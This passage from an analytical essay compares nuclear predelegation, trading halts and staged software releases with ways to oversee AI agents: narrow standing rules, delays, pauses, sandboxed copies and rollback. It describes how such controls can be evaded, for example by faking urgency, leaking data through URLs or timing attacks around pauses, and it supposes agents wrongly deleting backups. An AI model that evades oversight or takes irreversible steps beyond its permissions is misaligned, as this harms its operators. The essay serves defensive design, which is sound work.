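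Suppose also that this alarm goes off 40 times a year and is real once. Blocking the server's outgoing traffic does 1 unit of harm each time, erasing the server does 50, and losing the whole database does 1,000. A sixth of the data leaves in the first minute, which does about 167 units of harm.

| Response | Cost of the response over 40 alarms | Cost of the stolen data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
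| Call the engineer and wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Block the server after one minute | 40 | 167 | 207 |
| Erase the server after one minute | 2,000 | 167 | 2,167 |

Authorizing an agent in advance to block the server is worthwhile, but authorizing it to erase the server is worse than doing nothing. The two actions are equally fast, so lack of time alone doesn't justify giving an agent broad powers.

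The rule might read as follows.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 5 gigabytes a minute leave the customer database for an unapproved address, according to both the network monitor and the database's own log |
| Permitted action | Block outgoing traffic from that server |
| Limits | No deletion, no action against outside computers, and no more than three servers blocked in one night |
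| Expiry | The authority lapses after 90 days unless the head of security renews it |
| Reporting | Phone the engineer at once and save the evidence where the agent can't change it |
| Revocation | Either of two engineers can lift the block or suspend the rule without going through the agent |

The trigger is a number because an agent can't be trusted to judge Eisenhower's condition, that there is no time to ask. It might interpret its permission as broadly as LeMay did. A separate program should check the trigger and only then release the password for the block. This would not have worked for nuclear commanders, who had to be able to act even after losing every outside link. A company's network is usually still running during an emergency, so its agent doesn't need to hold emergency powers the rest of the time.

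The limit on servers prevents one faulty update from shutting down the whole business. But an intruder could exploit the limit by setting off three false alarms and then robbing a fourth server. If losing one database is much worse than a night without service, the company should raise the limit or keep more engineers on call. Feaver and Geers describe a similar problem with publicity, where revealing some of a predelegation policy helps to deter an enemy but revealing too much shows the enemy how to defeat it. Someone who knew the 5-gigabyte trigger could copy the data more slowly.

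Because the rule expires, somebody has to review it after the network has changed, as Johnson's advisers reviewed the instructions on China. Unlike Eisenhower, the company can also test the rule by running the trigger against last year's logs, counting how often it would have fired, and having staff stage a theft to see whether the block works.

### What the rules forbid

Governments have made several promises about human control of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, by the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit group, lists other government commitments, including the November 2024 agreement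 between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated a broader promise from Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions as well as executing them.

Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the list includes none from Israel or North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, though "automatic" could mean that officers have standing orders rather than that a machine decides.

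These commitments are aimed at machines, and none of those quoted on the list forbids predelegation to another person. An officer in a bunker with Perimeter's powers would therefore satisfy a promise of human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop". In its comments on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association reports no active talks among the major nuclear states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

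For other weapons, American policy allows much more delegation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials. The directive waives this requirement for supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming objects too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

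*Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets, which would include systems much like Maven. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

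None of these laws, pledges and policies sets a minimum time for human review. If a law guaranteed the president ten minutes to review a confirmed warning of a nuclear attack, then by Marsh's figures the president could still launch before impact in an ICBM attack, which leaves 17 to 21 minutes for review. A submarine attack leaves three minutes at most, so the law would in effect rule out launching before impact. A government that wants to keep the option of a prompt launch therefore has a reason not to set a minimum. Most operators of AI agents have no such reason, because their agents can wait. They could add to the standing rule that any irreversible step it doesn't cover must wait until a reviewer has had the evidence for ten minutes.

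## Fast steps that can be reversed

A broader design combines a ten-minute wait before an agent's irreversible steps with holding actions, which are fast, reversible steps that people or machines take while somebody is still checking the evidence. This eases the always/never dilemma because it allows a useful response at once while still requiring a second decision before anything final.

A doubtful alarm can justify launching bombers without justifying an order to attack, just as it can justify pausing an agent but not wiping a server. A reversible step can also allow more time to decide. As Marsh notes, bombers are less vulnerable once they are in the air, so a president no longer has to decide before the warheads land whether to use them.

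### Bombers that turned back by default

In 1958 General Thomas White, the US Air Force's chief of staff, worried that NORAD gave too little warning and that leaders would take too long to decide. His solution, a procedure called "Fail Safe", appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the procedure would begin when radar showed shapes that nobody could identify. Strategic Air Command would declare an alert and send a prepared war plan to some or all of its roughly 70 bases, and crews would then take off towards their targets.

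Each crew had instructions to turn back at a set point on the route unless it received a "go" word, so a crew whose radio failed went home. Commanders could therefore launch the aircraft on weak evidence, and whoever had authority to order an attack could use the flying time to find out more. In tests, 95% of the aircraft received the word. The other 5% would have turned back even in a real war, so the procedure slightly weakened positive control in order to keep negative control.

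White was too optimistic when he wrote that the procedure would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. B-52s on later airborne patrols crashed with nuclear weapons aboard in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium.

White did not want to launch missiles on the same evidence, because nobody could turn them back. According to the National Security Archive, analysts at the National Security Council similarly doubted around that time that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles based only on a warning system's alert.

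From September to December 1958, the Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously, flying from a base in Maine. According to Burr, headquarters often radioed the crews routine messages, and another version of the same kind of message would have committed them to combat. The routine messages tested the channel, but using one kind of message for both testing and real use is risky, as NORAD found in 1980 when its test messages turned into attack warnings.

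By 1980, Strategic Air Command had a smaller first step than takeoff. During the false alarms that June, its crews only started their engines. According to the Department of Defense, the command took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Starting engines saves less time than taking off, but it costs less and is harder to mistake for an attack.

### The Soviet preliminary command

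The Soviet Union did something similar with orders instead of aircraft. In peacetime, its command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig describes what would have happened after a warning:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and officers at the General Staff's command centre check it.
2. The duty officer sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders.
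3. If the leaders agree, they send the preliminary command, which opens the channels that a launch order would use.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to send the launch order.

Podvig thinks the threshold for taking the third step was "not prohibitively high" because that step launched nothing. The fifth step was not automatic either, since Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single explosion, assuming it was an accident.

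The Soviet Union could wait because it expected to lose most of its land-based force and still be able to retaliate. Podvig cites a document based on the assumption that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

The preliminary command was reversible in the sense that no weapon had left the ground, but it weakened negative control while it was in force. It removed a physical barrier to launching and gave the reserve command post its conditional authority. Similarly, a company that responds to an alarm by giving an agent emergency passwords should treat this as a risk, even if it can cancel the passwords later.

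### Trading halts

American stock exchanges have refined their holding actions since the Flash Crash of 2010, when a five-second pause in futures trading probably helped prices recover. The first new rule stopped trading in a stock after its price had moved 10% in five minutes, by which time some bad trades had gone through. In April 2013 the exchanges began to phase in price bands, which prevent such trades.

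The bands are centred on a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. According to the SEC, they extend 5%, 10% or 20% above and below that average for most stocks, with wider limits for very cheap ones, and they double near the opening and close of trading. If the average is $50 and the band is 5%, nobody can sell for less than $47.50. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's guide, and *Circuit Breaker*, a reference page for traders, describe a separate set of rules that covers the whole market.

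| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock stops for 5 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | All trading stops for the day |

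The price band takes effect immediately, without anyone having to make a judgement, and the longer pause gives people time to look for news or a faulty program. These pauses don't prevent a fall when investors still want to sell. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of them the index still closed more than 7% down.

### Isolated computers and staged updates

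Security teams have a similar option when they suspect an intruder controls a computer. Their software can cut the computer off from the network but keep one channel open for investigators. The intruder can no longer use that computer to reach others, and the files stay in place as evidence. If the suspicion proves wrong, the team reconnects the computer and has lost only the time it was offline.

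A staged release applies the same idea to software updates. The maker installs an update on a few computers, watches for trouble and then extends it to more. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update, which helps the program recognise new threats, and CrowdStrike sent these updates out quickly and without stages. An automatic checker should have rejected the file but had a bug. CrowdStrike also relied on a stress test from March and on earlier updates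 of the same type that had worked.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not reverse the damage to those that had crashed, many of which people had to fix by hand. It took until 29 July, ten days after the release, for about 99% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software to come back online, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

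If the first stage had covered 1% of the computers and lasted two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Everyone else would have waited two hours longer for protection against a new threat. CrowdStrike has since promised staged releases for these updates too. A company that changes its agents' instructions or permissions can likewise start with a few agents.

### Pausing, copying and rolling back agents

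The simplest holding action for an agent is a pause, but it does not have to stop all of the agent's work. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that holds one action until a person responds, while the agent carries on with others. A cap on speed or spending can limit losses without any alarm. For example, an agent limited to deleting ten files a minute can delete at most 80 in the eight minutes an engineer needs to reach the keyboard.

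A more ambitious method lets the agent work on copies. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's changes to a temporary copy of the files and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks everything together, then either applies the changes to the original files and releases what is in the outbox, or discards both.

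Checking the whole task can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step. In one example, an agent investigates a breakdown, reads logs containing a password, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may leak the password. If the message waits in an outbox, the system can trace the summary back to the logs before the message is sent.

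Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky tasks. An agent with no protection carried out the harmful action in every case. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 of the actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. A perfect score on 45 tasks is compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, and the team designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for. Even so, the gap between 14 and 45 is large. On two standard tests of ordinary work, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

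Cordon slowed tasks moderately when the testers approved every risky step. The average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, or 22.7% longer. When they rejected the risky steps, tasks finished slightly sooner than without Cordon because the agent stopped earlier. Real reviewers would take much longer than a few seconds, so most of the delay in practice would come from waiting for them.

Undoing the agent's work on the copy typically took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could then resume its task in all 15 trials. Two standard commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, left a median of 73 differences behind, and the agent could not resume in any trial. An undo command may therefore run without errors and still not fully restore the earlier state.

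Restoring files is also not enough if a running program still has their later contents in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and running programs together, recording only what has changed since the last save. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and restoring takes 1.86, whereas two existing systems took between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds for each operation. Saving before each of 1,000 actions would take about 11 seconds in total, and DeltaBox hides this delay by saving while the model works out its next step. It was designed to let agents try many solutions to a problem, but an overseer could use it to undo mistakes.

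When exact reversal is impossible, an agent may be able to compensate, for example by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails.

In the bomber procedure, White relied on crews to remember a briefing and turn back. An AI agent may lose an instruction, as OpenClaw did, so the software around it has to enforce the hold. Cordon does this by intercepting the agent's requests to its tools, but it can't protect against a tool whose effects it doesn't detect.

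### What a ten-minute delay buys

In the earlier backup example, the fast agent deletes the backups 180 seconds after the first sign of trouble, but detecting and confirming the problem, reaching the engineer and stopping the agent take 360 seconds. Suppose the company now delays every irreversible action by ten minutes.

| Seconds (illustrative) | No delay | Ten-minute delay | Ten-minute delay, engineer hard to reach |
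|---|---|---|---|
| Decision window | 180 | 780 | 780 |
| All steps other than review | 360 | 360 | 660 |
| **Review time** | **−180** | **420** | **120** |

The engineer gets seven minutes to review the deletion, or two if the first call goes unanswered. But if the engineer's response time follows the formula for unresolved alarms, with an average of three minutes, then in about 4% of cases the deletion will go ahead before the engineer opens the log. The company can avoid this by holding the deletion until somebody answers. That is sensible for backups, but then one absent engineer can block the work indefinitely.

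The burden depends mostly on how many actions the company treats as irreversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 62.1% change nothing and 21.5% have irreversible effects, with the rest in between. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the originals, and nearly all the others were more severe.

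Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing test tasks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or 1.57 times per run. If each request paused the agent for ten minutes, the average task would take almost 16 minutes longer. But the rules also require approval for actions that people could reverse with some effort. If only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's figures, and only those needed approval, the average delay would be about 35 seconds, since each run had about seven actions.

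The time reviewers need varies just as much. At a minute per review, 1,000 tasks would need about 26 hours of review under the broad rules and about one hour under the narrow definition. But the narrow definition may miss attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 recorded attacks to a particular action. The broad rules would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule covering only the most serious actions would have paused nine.

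Suppose a ten-minute delay does 1 unit of harm, losing the backups does 10,000, and the delay lets the engineer stop nine bad deletions out of ten. The delay is then worthwhile if more than one deletion in 9,000 is bad. But delay isn't worthwhile for every irreversible action. A hospital's message warning patients about a contaminated medicine can't be recalled either, but holding it for ten minutes could hurt somebody. The agent needs authority in advance to send such messages, with tight limits on when it may do so.

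### When holding actions do harm

A holding action can look like the start of an attack. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations about American bombers flying towards its borders with nuclear weapons. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958), the Soviet delegate called the flights provocative and warned that they could start an atomic war. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, replied that bombers kept on the ground would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack".

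Both had a point. President Eisenhower worried about such misunderstandings. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, his military advisers had told him that the United States must retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be heading towards it, and he thought the Soviets might feel the same way about an American flight.

One remedy is to let the other side see what is happening. The United States proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic, and ten of the UN Security Council's eleven members voted for it, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Another remedy is to choose a less visible step, such as starting engines or sending the preliminary command. For AI agents, the problem arises mainly in cyber defence, where cutting off one computer alerts an intruder. If the intruder controls several computers, the defender may do better to isolate them all at once.

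False pauses also add up. The monitor in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 harmless actions in every million. Pausing each one for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours, though a second automatic check, like the one in Claude Code, could release most of these actions quickly. Holding only the flagged action, as in *Right to History*, reduces the burden further but doesn't eliminate it, because that system charges a fifth of the resources set aside for an action even if a person rejects it or never answers.

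Some effects can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own working memory, which its operator can always roll back, from the outside world, which the operator can restore only in part. For example, deleting a leaked message doesn't make its readers forget it. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends saving a copy before any destructive step inside the system, but requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions outside it, such as sending an email.

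Leaks are also harder to spot than deletions. An agent can leak private data by putting it in the address of a web page, and the request to open that page looks like harmless reading. Waghmare and Sufi's rules caught 11 of the 29 attacks only because they treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read any data.

Rolling back an agent's mistake can also erase work done after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old copy of a file always erased any changes a colleague had made after the agent's edit. A method that removed only the agent's changes preserved the colleague's work when the two had edited different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the method left the file as it was for a person to sort out. Tests of a rollback system should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

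People can exploit a pause they know about. An attacker might trigger false alarms to keep a rival's agents idle, or start a harmful deletion at three in the morning, hoping the ten-minute pause will end before anyone wakes up. A trader who sees the market down 6.5% may rush to sell before trading halts at 7%. Holding the riskiest actions until someone responds removes the advantage of attacking at night, and limiting how often one source can trigger a pause makes it harder to keep agents idle.

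*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns that if a system acts more readily when a matter seems urgent, an attacker can make it less cautious by faking urgency. An email might tell an agent to wire money within five minutes or lose a contract. The bomber procedure suggests a good defence: urgency should speed up only the steps that people can reverse. The agent could prepare the payment and phone the finance director at once, but the money would stay in the account until the director approved the transfer.
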